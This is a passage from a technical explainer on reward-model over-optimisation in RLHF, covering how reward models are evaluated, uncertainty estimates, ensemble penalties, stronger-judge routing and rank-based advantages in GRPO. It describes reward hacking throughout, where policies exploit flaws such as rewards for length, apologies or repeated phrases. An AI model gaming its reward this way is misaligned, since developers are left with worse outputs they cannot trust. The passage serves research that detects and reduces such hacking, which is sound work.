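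Accuracy also counts harmless errors. If a reward model overrates a response but still scores it below the policy's average, training will generally not make that response more likely. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) adjusted accuracy to ignore such errors and tested the adjusted measure with 13 reward models and four language models. It usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

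All these studies predict how good the trained policy will be. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tried to predict over-optimisation itself. They fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to the gold scores, $f$, and the proxy scores, $g$, and measured the area between the curves:

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

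They then compared 16 ways of building a mathematics benchmark. The design used in RewardBench, an older and widely used benchmark, pairs a correct solution written by a person with a wrong one from GPT-4. Accuracy on this design explained only 1–3% of the variation in $\gamma$ between reward models. The human solutions were about half as long as machine-written ones, so a reward model could tell them apart by style. Accuracy on a design that compares three correct responses with three incorrect ones, all from a mix of models, explained 84–94% of the variation.

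That is a big improvement, but $\gamma$ measures the gap between the curves, which isn't over-optimisation by itself. If the proxy reward rises twice as fast as the gold reward, $\gamma$ is 1 even if the gold reward never falls. If the proxy reward equals $d$ for the curve in the table above, $\gamma$ is only about 0.7 at $n = 1{,}000$, although quality has already peaked.

Reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict have a similar problem. In *R-Align* (2026), the accuracy of their verdicts correlated at only 0.37 with the performance of policies trained using those models. A score based on both the verdict and the reasoning correlated at 0.95. However, the models' accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and accuracy is unlikely to correlate strongly with performance over such a narrow range.

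On this evidence, benchmark accuracy is useful for rejecting poor reward models and for choosing one for best-of-n, but developers can't use it to predict when the gold reward will start to fall in a training run.

### Measuring without a gold model

In a real project, the preferences come from people or from a judge, and there is no gold model. Human ratings of the trained policy are the closest substitute. Frick, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, trained policies with different reward models and had users of a crowd-sourcing platform compare the results. They call a full training run the gold standard for evaluating a reward model, but prohibitively expensive. Rating every checkpoint would cost even more, so it makes sense to track the run with cheaper measures and have people rate only a few checkpoints.

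The usual cheaper way to measure over-optimisation is to grade responses with a judge from a different model family. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trains policies on a judge that checks responses against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, it grades the policy's responses to a separate set of prompts with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family, and records both scores and the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger one rejects. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which must agree on each criterion. Each model matched medical and scientific graders about as well as human experts match one another.

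*Rubric Dropout* argues that a fixed bias in the stronger judge shifts its whole curve by a constant, and so can't make the curve fall while the training judge's curve rises. That is true of a bias that affects every response equally, but most known biases depend on the response. If both judges score long answers higher and the policy's answers keep getting longer, both curves can rise without any improvement in quality. A fall in the stronger judge's curve is therefore better evidence of over-optimisation than a rise is of progress.

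Tasks with checkable answers avoid this problem. Kim and colleagues used accuracy on mathematics problems alongside their gold model, and Malik and colleagues averaged scores on nine standard tests. Such tests can miss other damage, since a policy may still solve equations after its prose has become unreadable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends adding safety tests and prompts written to provoke failures.

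Length and style are very easy to track. Useful measures include the average response length, the share of responses that contain lists or apologies, and the phrases that recur across unrelated prompts. In one case described in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), the reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Counting the word "galactic" would have revealed the problem in Baldo and colleagues' short stories.

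A change in style alone is not enough to establish over-optimisation, because better answers are sometimes longer. A proxy reward that rises while the independent score doesn't is more worrying, and the developer should then read the responses on which the two scores disagree most. When rewards are based on ranks within a group, the average reward can stay flat whether quality improves or declines, so the developer also needs a scorer that stays fixed throughout the run.

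### Five conditions for a fair test

Remedies for over-optimisation include penalties, ensembles and different ways of comparing responses. Advocates of a remedy can usually show a chart on which it beats a baseline. Five conditions determine how strongly that chart supports the remedy.

1. The evaluator must be independent of the training judge. Otherwise a policy that has merely learned to please the judge will look better. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses its evaluation judge only after training. Even this protection weakens if researchers use the evaluator to pick the best checkpoint and then report its score for that checkpoint, because they have then selected for the evaluator's errors.

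2. The comparison must be at equal KL divergence or along the whole run. A remedy that only slows training can otherwise pass for one that prevents over-optimisation. Suppose two runs both follow the curve in the table, and after the same number of steps the baseline has reached $d = 3.16$ and the remedy $d = 2$. The remedy leads by 1.00 to 0.66, but the baseline also scored 1.00 when it was at $d = 2$, and stopping it there would have worked just as well. If the methods use up KL divergence very differently, as best-of-n and PPO do, researchers should compare the full curves and the heights of their peaks.

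3. Both sides must use the same reward model and the same information. Without this, a method gets the credit for a better judge. If a large judge that reads whole groups of responses beats a small reward model that scores them one at a time, the cause may be the judge's size. The proper baseline is the same large judge scoring each response alone, with the same instructions, the same reference answers and a similar amount of computation. The reward scale needs care too, because a remedy that shrinks all the rewards acts like a stronger KL penalty.

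4. Each side needs repeated runs, or chance may look like an effect. If the final gold reward varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.14, even when the remedy does nothing. Three runs on each side bring it down to 0.08. Razin and colleagues and Shang and colleagues both used three. Testing one trained policy on thousands of prompts doesn't help with this, since all the prompts share whatever luck that policy had in training. If the remedy changes how the reward model is trained, researchers should repeat that step as well.

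5. Training must last long enough for the baseline to pass its peak. In a shorter test the baseline has nothing to be cured of, and a useful remedy can look like a pure cost. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), Razin and colleagues' policies improved more when trained on a proxy than on the gold reward itself. A researcher who stopped there would have concluded that the proxy was the better reward. Rare flaws also take time to matter. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on sufficiently improbable responses barely affect training of a given length, but their guarantee weakens exponentially as training gets longer. Reporting only the best checkpoint, as Malik and colleagues do for PPO, hides the decline in another way. It shows how good a policy can get if someone stops the run at the right moment, which developers without a reliable measure of quality can't count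 on doing.

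## Estimating reward uncertainty and penalising it

A reward model may give a response a score of 8 whether it was trained on thousands of similar comparisons or none, and the score alone does not show which. If developers could tell these cases apart, they could lower the scores based on little evidence, and the policy would gain less by exploiting them. This approach, called pessimism, requires an estimate of each score's uncertainty and a rule for converting that estimate into a penalty.

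Reward uncertainty is how far a score may lie from the value that more or better preference data would give it. It differs from disagreement among labellers. If people split evenly between two poems, a reward model that predicts 50% is correct, and more data won't change its prediction. Researchers distinguish this irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty from epistemic uncertainty, which data could reduce. A penalty meant to prevent over-optimisation should depend on epistemic uncertainty.

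### Ensembles

The most common way to estimate reward uncertainty is to train several reward models and measure how much their scores for a response differ. The models should agree where the training data determine the score and differ elsewhere, because each extrapolates differently. Using five models requires five training runs and, during policy training, five times the memory, and each model must score every response. To save memory, developers can share one base model and give each reward model only its own final layer or a small set of added weights.

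Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, reduced the compute an ensemble needs by sharing one network among ten output layers. They trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model on about 50,000 preference pairs, added nine output layers, froze the rest of the network and trained all ten output layers in parallel. On each of four benchmark sets, the ten scores for the same response had an average variance above 4. A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of two points, and under the Bradley-Terry model a response that leads by two points has an 88% chance of being preferred.

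Some of this spread may come from the arbitrary constant for each prompt, as Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also measured the difference in reward between the preferred and rejected responses, where these constants cancel. This difference also varied substantially across the ten models.

The ten models shared a frozen base, so they were less independent than the researchers' phrase "independently trained" implies. Fitting an output layer to fixed features is ordinary logistic regression, which usually has a single best solution. Much of the disagreement therefore probably came from random starting points and short training, since the ten layers were trained for only one pass over half of the data. Fully separate models could disagree more or less than these did.

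An early test found that disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble was a poor guide to error. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) fine-tuned ensembles of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They used a reward model trained on all the data in place of the labellers, so that every pair had a correct answer, and checked whether the ensemble's members disagreed most where its predictions were furthest from that model's. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, so even the larger ensemble's disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error. Using disagreement to choose which comparisons to label produced a reward model no better than one trained on a random selection.

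The models' overall predictions were nevertheless well calibrated, in that people chose a summary about as often as the models predicted. This common check doesn't distinguish a model's lack of knowledge from disagreement among labellers, so a reward model can be well calibrated without being able to identify its own mistakes.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained model. Later evidence supports this. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) compared ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. Both did better than a single reward model, and those with separately pretrained members generalised better. But pretraining several models costs far more than fine-tuning several copies of one, so few developers can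 afford it.

### Uncertainty from a single model

A reward model's final layer multiplies the response's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response, by a list of weights. Preference data determine these weights well in directions where the training embeddings vary a lot and poorly elsewhere. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, turn this into a formula. If $e$ is the embedding of a new response and $e_i$ are those in the training data, the uncertainty is

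$$U = b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = cI + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top$$

where $b$ sets the degree of caution and $c$ is a small constant that keeps $M$ invertible.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, $b$ and $c$ are both 1, and the training data contain 100 responses at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1). A new response at (1, 0) gets an uncertainty of $\sqrt{1/101} \approx 0.10$, and one at (0, 1) gets $\sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.71$. The method works with an existing reward model. Developers compute $M^{-1}$ once, and each new estimate then takes roughly $d^2$ multiplications for an embedding of length $d$, or about 17 million for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. This is negligible compared with the computation needed to run the model.

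The formula counts every response separately, which is a weakness because a comparison only gives information about the difference between two responses. If both responses in every pair share a feature, such as a topic, that feature counts as well studied in $M$, although the data contain no information about its effect on the reward.

To check the estimate, Zhang and colleagues used a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy to score the policy's responses every ten steps of a PPO run. Uncertainty rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less well, particularly on summaries, as did an ensemble of five. However, both the gap and the uncertainty tend to grow during training, as KL divergence does, so we should expect some correlation. A stricter test would check whether, among responses from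 the same training step, the most uncertain are also the most overrated.

Another option is to train the reward model to output a distribution. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), Sun, Cheng and colleagues give an 8-billion-parameter reward model two outputs, the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $s$ of a normal distribution. The predicted chance that the first response wins is the Bradley-Terry probability averaged over both distributions:

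$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(z)\big], \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_1 - \mu_2,\; s_1^2 + s_2^2\big)$$

Wide distributions pull this probability towards 50%, so training widens them where labels conflict. The method adds one output and some random sampling during training, and its accuracy on a standard benchmark was about the same as an ordinary reward model's. But a single pair can't determine the width, because a 73% chance of winning fits a one-point gap with no spread as well as it fits a gap of about two points with a standard deviation of 2 for each response.

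Sun and colleagues don't use the standard deviation directly as the uncertainty. They measure how much a response's distribution overlaps with those of many other responses. For two normal distributions, the overlap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 s_1 s_2}{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4(s_1^2+s_2^2)}\right)$$

To check this measure, they reversed a growing share of the training labels. Uncertainty rose until about half were reversed, then fell as the model became confident in the opposite preferences. They also tested the measure on mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text, which were unlike the training data. Uncertainty was 48–110% higher on these than on ordinary chat.

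The first result shows that the measure responds to conflicting labels, so a penalty based on it also falls on responses that people simply disagree about. A more serious problem with using overlap is that a response with a greatly inflated score overlaps little with the others and so counts as fairly certain, at least until the policy produces many more like it. For example, if both standard deviations are 1, two responses have an overlap of 1 when their means are equal, but only 0.14 when their means are four points apart.

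### Turning uncertainty into a penalty

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues compared three rules for combining the scores from an ensemble of reward models. Suppose five models score a response 8, 8, 8, 8 and −2.

- The mean is 6. It reduces independent errors but ignores disagreement.
- The minimum is −2. If at least one model doesn't overrate the response, the combined score won't either.
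- The mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance depends on $\lambda$. The variance is 20 if the sum of squared deviations, 80, is divided by one fewer than the number of models. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the result is −4.

The last result is lower than any model's score. Coste and colleagues divide by the number of models instead, which gives a variance of 16 and a result of −2.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one formula that contains all three rules. They imagine an adversary who picks the distribution of rewards, $Q$, to make the response look as bad as possible, but pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence for departing from the distribution $p$ that the developer believes in:

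$$\tilde r = \min_Q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p) \Big\}$$

The adversary's best choice is to multiply the probability of each possible reward by $e^{-r/\beta}$ and rescale. Substituting this back gives

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

For the five scores at $\beta = 1$, the adversary puts 99.98% of the weight on the model that gave −2. This lowers the expected reward to about −2.0, and adding the KL penalty of about 1.6 gives a pessimistic reward of about −0.4.

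As $\beta$ grows, departing from $p$ becomes too expensive and the formula approaches the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, it approaches the minimum. If $p$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, the formula is exactly $\mu - s^2/2\beta$, which is the variance rule with $\lambda = 1/2\beta$. For other distributions, the variance rule is only an approximation, and the five scores are far from normal:

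| $\beta$ | Exact pessimistic reward | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.05 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.39 | −4.00 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −94.00 |

The choice of rule can reverse which response a policy favours. Suppose all five models score a second response 5, and the reference policy gives both responses equal probability. At $\beta = 1$, a policy trained on the mean favours the disputed response by 2.7 to 1, while one trained on the exact pessimistic reward favours the undisputed response by about 220 to 1. If the four models were right and the fifth was wrong, the pessimistic policy favours the worse response.

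The case for pessimism depends on the believed reward distribution being wrong in a harmful direction. Because training selects for inflated scores, an average that is accurate for ordinary responses will be too high for the ones that training finds. If the distribution were correct, and the developer cared only about expected reward minus the KL penalty, the mean would be the right choice. Hahami and colleagues derive an optimistic version, $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, from a Bayesian argument in which uncertainty raises the reward.

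Hahami and colleagues recommend the normal approximation as a default for small ensembles, even though it can fall below every member's score. They argue that a few models can't show the finer shape of the distribution. But a few models also give a poor estimate of the variance. With five models, the variance estimate typically has a relative error of 71%, even if the scores are normal. A developer who uses the approximation could at least stop it from falling below the lowest score.

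Setting $\lambda$ to $1/(2\beta)$ also gives values very different from those in use. Coste and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 0.1 in PPO experiments, and their usual KL coefficient was 0.01, for which the formula gives 50. Hahami and colleagues allow the adversary's coefficient to differ from the policy's, but then the developer has to tune it again. Their work is theoretical, and they did not test the formula's value in training.

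These rules can fail when the reward models' scores differ by a constant for each prompt. If one model scores every answer to a prompt ten points below the others, the minimum is always that model's score, and the ensemble is no better than a single reward model for that prompt. Subtracting each model's average score for the group of answers before combining them avoids this.

### Results in training

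Coste and colleagues adapted the design of Gao and colleagues. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model had 7 billion and most of the proxies had 44 million. Each ensemble contained five proxies trained with different random seeds on the same comparisons of responses to 46,000 prompts. Because human annotators often disagree, the researchers also ran a version with 25% of the labels reversed at random.

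With best-of-n sampling up to 12,500 samples, the ensembles' final gold reward was about 30% higher than the single-proxy average when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. With noisy labels, using the ensemble's mean reward still led to over-optimisation, while using the minimum or penalising variance did not. Part of the gain arises because the comparison was made at the end of the run, after the gold reward under single proxies had passed its peak.

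In PPO, taking the minimum or penalising variance reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward. With noisy labels, disagreement among the five proxies grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on their mean, but by only about 20% with a variance penalty, so the penalty kept the policy away from responses on which the proxies disagreed. Ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well, and both did better than ensembles of three.

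These results come from a test that favours ensembles. The gold model supplied the labels, and the errors added to them were random, so unlike most real preference data, these data contained no consistent human bias that all five proxies could learn.

Zhang and colleagues' method, AdvPO, uses their last-layer estimate to look for the single set of final-layer weights that is worst for the policy as a whole. Penalising each response separately would mean assuming the worst about all of them at once, which may be impossible. Suppose two reward functions are consistent with the data. One overrates response A by two points and underrates B by two, and the other does the reverse. Separate penalties would take two points off both responses, although neither function overrates both, and a policy that gives A and B equally often would get the right average reward under either. AdvPO also measures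 the policy's reward relative to that of a set of good reference answers.

They compared policies trained from 7-billion-parameter models, using GPT-4's verdict when it was the same in both orders and a vote of three people otherwise:

| AdvPO against | Dialogue: wins / losses | Summaries: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31% / 20% | 75% / 18% |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5% / 25% | 55% / 39% |
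| Ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models | 43% / 30.5% | 77% / 20% |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5% / 30.5% | 74% / 17% |

Much of AdvPO's advantage over PPO on summaries came from the reference answers. When PPO also had them, AdvPO's lead shrank from 57 points to 16, and a lead of that size on only 100 prompts has a standard error of nearly 10 points. The ensemble comparison is also uneven, because the ensemble's members were smaller than AdvPO's reward model. The version that penalised each response separately, without reference answers, is a fairer test of the uncertainty estimate. It beat plain PPO by 6.5 points on dialogue and 20 on summaries.

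Sun and colleagues' distributional reward model delayed over-optimisation but did not prevent it. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO and measured quality with a separate reward model, trained on the other half of the preference data. Quality began to fall after about 1,500 steps with an ordinary reward model, slightly later with an ensemble of five, and after about 3,000 steps with the distributional model, which also produced the highest peak quality. Both halves came from the same sources, so the evaluation model probably shared some of the training model's biases.

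In some experiments, pessimism made training safer without improving the average result. Banerjee and colleagues multiplied the KL penalty for each response by the variance of its reward, so the policy had to stay closer to the reference policy where the reward model's ten output layers disagreed. They trained 80 small GPT-2 policies this way and 80 with ordinary PPO, then scored them with a larger reward model. Only 5% of the variance-weighted policies ended up worse than the reference policy, compared with 29% of the PPO policies, but the difference in average reward (0.34 against 0.31) could be due to chance. Their tests on larger policies are less informative because the same judge provided both the training reward and the evaluation. Other researchers apply uncertainty weights to the advantages in GRPO, or build pessimism into training that uses no separate reward model.

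### Errors that every model shares

All the ensemble rules depend on disagreement between the models. If all five models give a poor response a reward of 8 because each has learned to reward confident language, the variance is zero and the mean, the minimum and the pessimistic reward are all 8.

Adding models to the ensemble doesn't solve this. Each model's error has a part that all the models share and a part of its own. Averaging $K$ models divides the variance of the individual part by $K$ but doesn't reduce the shared part. In the earlier best-of-eight example, averaging five models with fully independent errors would raise the expected quality of the chosen response from 1.0 to 1.3. If half of the error variance is shared, five models raise it only to about 1.1, and adding more can't raise it above 1.16.

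*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives the corresponding result for policies. As an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its mean converges to the optimal policy for the average reward, including any bias in that average. It converges to the optimal policy for the gold reward only if the members' errors average to zero.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that several kinds of reward hacking survived even in ensembles of separately pretrained reward models, because all the members overrated the same responses. They call this herding. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* shows where ensembles do help. Reward models that performed alike on ordinary data gave very different scores to the policy's outputs, and best-of-n with one of them favoured responses on which the models tended to disagree. Ensembles can catch those responses.

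Last-layer estimates also miss this kind of error. Long answers are common in preference data, so their embeddings resemble those seen in training and their estimated uncertainty is low, even when the reward model gives them a large undeserved bonus for length. In such cases, a developer needs a source of judgement whose errors differ from the reward model's.

### Asking a stronger judge

A more capable language model could judge the responses, but having it judge every one during training is slow and expensive. Xu and colleagues therefore send it only the comparisons about which their reward model is uncertain. The reward model takes two responses together and predicts the difference between their rewards, so it doesn't matter that an arbitrary constant could be added to all the rewards for a prompt. It also outputs an uncertainty that grows with the pair's distance from the training data.

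1. The policy writes four responses to a prompt, and the reward model compares every pair.
2. If the uncertainty for a pair exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in early 2025, compares the two responses instead. Its verdict becomes a large positive or negative difference, or zero for a tie.
3. The advantage of each response is its average difference from the other three.

The researchers first tested the routing on RewardBench, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 6,766 preference pairs:

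| Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Time, uncertain pairs sent | Time, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s | 107 s |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s | 208 s |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 540 s | 361 s |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s | 541 s |
| 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s | 1,113 s |

The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, so comparing equal numbers of calls slightly overstates the benefit of selecting pairs by uncertainty. Selecting by uncertainty was still more accurate at equal time. Sending the judge the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs took 540 seconds and gave 90.6% accuracy, while sending a random 42.5% took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%.

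RM-Bench, a harder benchmark, includes pairs in which the worse response has the more attractive style. The reward model alone ranked 44.9% of these pairs correctly, which is below chance. Accuracy on them rose to 65.3% when the judge received the most uncertain 44% of all the benchmark's pairs, and to 78.9% when it received every pair. The gap between those two results comes largely from pairs that the reward model ranked wrongly but with too little uncertainty for them to be sent to the judge. A developer could find some of these errors by also sending the judge a random sample of the confident comparisons.

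The gains in the trained policy were smaller. Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 20,000 prompts. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, was 28.1% without the judge and 29.8% when the judge decided the uncertain comparisons, which were 18.3% of the total and took 21,363 calls. Sending the judge about as many randomly chosen comparisons gave 28.5%. On another benchmark, MT-Bench, the best score was the same whether the judge received uncertain or random comparisons. They report one result for each setting, so differences of a point or so could be due to chance.

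## Turning reward-model scores into comparisons within a group

Ensembles and stronger judges add models to a training run. Another remedy needs less compute because it keeps the same reward model and changes only how training uses its scores. A response is rewarded for scoring higher than other responses, and the size of the margin matters little or not at all.

Labellers recorded which of two responses was better but not by how much, so the order of two scores should be more reliable than the size of the gap between them, mainly when the gap is large. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a small gap determines how often labellers disagree, so the preference data contain information about small gaps but almost none about large ones. A lead of 5 points predicts that a response wins 99.3% of the time and a lead of 10 points predicts 99.995%, which are too close to tell apart with any realistic dataset.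 A policy that exploits a reward model does so by finding responses with very large leads. Ignoring the size of those leads should therefore do little harm and might remove much of the incentive to exploit the reward model.

### Four uses of the same scores

Suppose the policy generates $G$ responses to a prompt, and the reward model gives them scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$ with mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$. In ordinary GRPO, the advantage of response $i$ is its standardised score, $(r_i - \bar r)/s$.

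Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, replace this with evenly spaced ranks from 2 for the highest score to −2 for the lowest. If $\rho(i)$ is the place of response $i$, counting from 1 for the best, then

$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4\,(\rho(i) - 1)}{G-1}$$

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models via Group Preference Reward Shaping*, use the win rate within the group. Their method, GPRS, finds the share of the group that a response equals or beats, itself included, and subtracts the group's average:

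$$B_i = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} \mathbf{1}[r_i \ge r_j], \qquad A_i = B_i - \text{mean}(B_1,\dots,B_G)$$

A fourth formula compares each response with answers from outside the group. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, sample $M$ answers to the same prompt from the reference policy, score them, and set the reward to

$$\tilde r_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r_i - r_{\text{ref}}^{m}\big)$$

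Preference as Reward (PAR) uses as the reward the Bradley-Terry probability, under the reward model, that the response would beat a reference answer. PAR works with both PPO and GRPO, and GRPO still standardises the resulting rewards within the group.

In this example, a group of eight responses has scores of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 and 6.0. The response that scored 6.0 is no better than the others but contains something that the reward model overrates. For the fourth formula, the example also includes one reference answer, with a score of 1.3.

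| Score | Standardised | Rank from −2 to 2 | Centred win rate | Preference probability | Preference probability, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 2.63 | 2.00 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 2.54 |
| 1.6 | −0.18 | 1.43 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| 1.5 | −0.25 | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.55 | −0.07 |
| 1.4 | −0.31 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.52 | −0.22 |
| 1.3 | −0.38 | −0.29 | −0.06 | 0.50 | −0.36 |
| 1.0 | −0.57 | −2.00 | −0.44 | 0.43 | −0.80 |

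The spurious score raises the group's mean to 1.89, above the score of every other response. Ordinary GRPO therefore makes all seven others less likely, including the best of them. Without the spurious response, the response that scored 1.6 would have had an advantage of 1.5. Ranking gives it an advantage of 1.43, which is nearly as high.

Ranking cuts the spurious response's share of the group's positive advantage from 100% to 44%, but that response still gets a larger advantage than every better answer. In small groups, standardising already limits how much a single outlier can gain, since no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ in a group of $G$ responses. The limit is 2.65 for a group of eight, so a score of 60 would have given the outlier hardly more advantage than its 6.0 did. For a group of 64 the limit is 7.9, so ranking makes more difference to the outlier's advantage.

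When no two scores are equal, each value in the rank column is the centred win rate multiplied by 4.57. Any difference in how the two methods train must therefore come from the size of the advantages, which matters a great deal in the experiments.

The preference probability keeps more of the original gaps. The sigmoid is nearly straight close to zero, so small gaps stay almost in proportion and only large ones shrink. In GRPO, standardising then undoes most of this shrinking, at least for this group. The spurious response ends with an advantage of 2.54, barely less than before, and the response that scored 1.6 ends with 0.08.

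### The errors each formula removes

The formulas deal differently with the five kinds of error described earlier.

| Error | Standardised score | Ranks and win rates | Preference probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant for each prompt | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Distorted scale | Only a uniform stretch removed | Removed | Remains, between limits of 0 and 1 |
| Random judge noise | Remains | Remains where it changes the order | Remains |
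| Ignorance about unfamiliar responses | Remains | Wrong order remains, size of error capped | Wrong order remains, size of error capped |
| Shared bias | Remains | Remains | Remains |

The constant cancels in the preference probability too, because the reward model also adds it to the reference answer's score. But doubling all the scores changes the preference probability. A one-point lead over the reference answer becomes a two-point lead, so the reward rises from 0.73 to 0.88.

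No formula corrects a reward model's bias towards one kind of answer. Suppose the model scores every long answer one point too high. A long answer that should score 1.0 then scores 2.0 and ranks above a short answer that correctly scores 1.8, whichever formula is used. Using ranks instead of scores can make this worse, because a lead of 0.2 then counts as a whole place, the same as a lead of 4 would.

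Ranking helps most with rare, extreme errors. In an earlier example, 1 response in 1,000 had a true quality of −2 and a proxy reward of 8, while the others varied normally. Training on the raw scores at $\beta = 1$ produced a policy that returned the flawed response 52% of the time, with an average quality of about −0.6 and a KL divergence of 3.4. If the reward is instead a response's win rate against answers from the reference policy, the optimal policy is almost the same as best-of-n sampling, which also uses only the order of the scores. Best-of-80 also has a KL divergence of 3.4, but it returns the flawed response for only 8% of prompts and has an average quality of about 1.4.

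The benefit is real because raw scores and win rates are compared at equal KL divergence. With raw scores, the policy gains so much from the flawed response that it uses most of its allowed divergence to make that response more likely. With win rates, the flawed response gets only a slightly higher reward than an ordinary good one. Stronger optimisation still causes the collapse. GRPO also compares responses with others from the current policy, not the reference policy. As the current policy improves, ordinary answers win less often, while a response with a hugely inflated score keeps winning.

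If the 6.0 had been a real breakthrough, ranking would have under-rewarded it, giving it only slightly more than the 1.6. GPRS also counts a tie as a win for both sides, which distorts training on answers that are simply right or wrong. If one of eight answers is correct, its win rate is 1 and each wrong answer's is 7/8, a lead of only 0.125. If seven are correct, each leads the wrong one by 0.875. GPRS therefore reinforces correct answers least on the prompts where they are rarest. Counting a tie as half a win would make the lead 0.5 in both cases.

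### What GRPO optimises

Ordinary GRPO already reduces scores to comparisons when each group has two responses. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that the standardised scores are then always 1 and −1, unless the raw scores are equal. For example, scores of 1 and 3 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, while scores of 1 and 1.01 have a mean of 1.005 and a standard deviation of 0.005. Both pairs give the same advantages, so only the order of the scores affects the update. A response's expected advantage is its chance of beating a fresh response from the current policy minus its chance of losing to one. Apart from a constant and a scale factor, this is also the reward in Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to win pairwise comparisons against itself.

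In very large groups, the mean and standard deviation settle at their true values for the current policy, and the expected advantage becomes

$$a(y) = \frac{r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}[r(x,y')]}{\sigma_\pi(x)}$$

where $\sigma_\pi(x)$ is the standard deviation of the policy's rewards for that prompt. The gaps between scores matter again, but only in proportion to the spread. Dividing the reward by $\sigma_\pi(x)$ has the same effect as multiplying the KL coefficient by it, so the effective coefficient is $\beta\sigma_\pi(x)$. As the policy settles on one kind of answer, the spread shrinks and the penalty weakens, just when the policy has moved furthest.

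Vojnovic and Yun then ask which policies are stationary, meaning that an update leaves them unchanged. For any response that such a policy still produces,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{1 - a(y)/\beta}$$

Optimising the standard RLHF objective instead multiplies the reference probability by an exponential of the reward. GRPO differs partly because of its penalty. *DeepSeekMath* introduced this penalty as an estimate of the usual KL divergence, but near a stationary policy its gradient matches that of the reverse divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$.

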